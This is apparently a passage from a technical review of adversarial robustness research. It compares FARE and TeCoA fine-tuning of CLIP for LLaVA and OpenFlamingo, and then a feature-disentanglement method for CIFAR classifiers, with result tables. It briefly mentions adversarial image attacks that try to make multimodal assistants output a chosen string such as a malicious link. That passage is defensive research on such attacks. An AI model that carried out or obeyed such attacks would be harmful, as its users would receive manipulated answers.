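The main alternative, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP with cross-entropy on labelled ImageNet images. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this can distort the embeddings of anything outside the ImageNet classes. TeCoA's loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so the length can change during training, and LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use both direction and length.

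They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs, using about 0.2% of the compute of its original training, and used the fine-tuned model in both systems without retraining anything else. The table gives scores averaged over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. These averages are not accuracies, because caption scores can exceed 100.

| Image network (training budget) | LLaVA: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | OpenFlamingo: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
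|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is largest on clean images, at 5 to 10 points. Under attack it leads by up to five points, except on OpenFlamingo at 4/255, where the FARE version trained at 2/255 is slightly worse. Even the best version loses more than half of its clean LLaVA score under attack at 4/255. These attacks are designed to make the answer as bad as possible. The versions trained at 4/255 fully resisted attacks designed to force one particular output, such as a malicious link.

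### Separating the features that an attack confuses

Researchers also fine-tune ordinary classifiers, mainly to save time. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tracked three such methods in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025) and found that the distance between clean and attacked features grew during fine-tuning. One was ARREST, which explicitly ties attacked features to those of the original network.

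They attribute the growing gap to components of the features that the attack confuses, and try to separate these out. Their method shares the abbreviation AFD with Adversarial Feature Desensitization but is unrelated to it. Two linear layers split the features of an attacked image into a part to keep, $f_1$, and a confused part, $f_2$. The layer that produces $f_2$ learns to predict the most likely wrong class. The rest of the network trains on

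$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(f_1) + 25\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(f_1, h_0(x)\big) - 0.25\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(f_1, f_2\big),$$

where Dist is 1 minus the cosine and $h_0$ is the original, frozen network. The second term resembles FARE and the third pushes $f_1$ away from the confused part. After training, the layer that produces $f_1$ merges into the final linear layer, so the finished network has its ordinary architecture. ANCRA and FGAA, by contrast, keep extra steps at test time that mislead attacks.

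The table gives results for WRN-34-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, from scratch | 85.68 | 49.22 | 57.67 | 25.25 |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 87.42 | 48.49 | 64.92 | 23.59 |
| ARREST | 88.42 | 49.45 | 69.52 | 24.55 |
| Disentangling | 88.08 | 51.62 | 68.51 | 27.62 |

Disentangling is about two points more robust than the best other method on each dataset. The comparison with TRADES is less fair, because Zhou and colleagues report only the last epoch, when TRADES has usually overfitted. The public TRADES network, which has the same architecture, is 1.5 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than the disentangling network, though its clean accuracy is three points lower. Disentangling has a clearer advantage in training time. On a ResNet-18, its ordinary training plus fine-tuning took 1,510 seconds,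 compared with 6,360 for TRADES.

The evidence for why the method works is weaker than the evidence that it works. ARREST ended with a feature gap of 0.453, almost twice the 0.236 of plain fine-tuning, yet it was slightly more robust on the ResNet-18. The researchers measured the gap as the largest difference in any single feature. This difference also grows if all the features get larger, and the penalties in ARREST and in the researchers' own method don't prevent that because they act only on angles.

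The separation is also incomplete. $f_2$ should be of little use for classifying clean images if it held only what the attack confuses, but on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 it still classified 58.2% of them correctly, compared with 65.7% for $f_1$. It is also unclear how much the split adds to a simple feature penalty. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with only the penalty that pulls features towards the original ones raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8%. Fine-tuning with only the disentangling layers raised it to 46.9%, and using both raised it to 47.4%.
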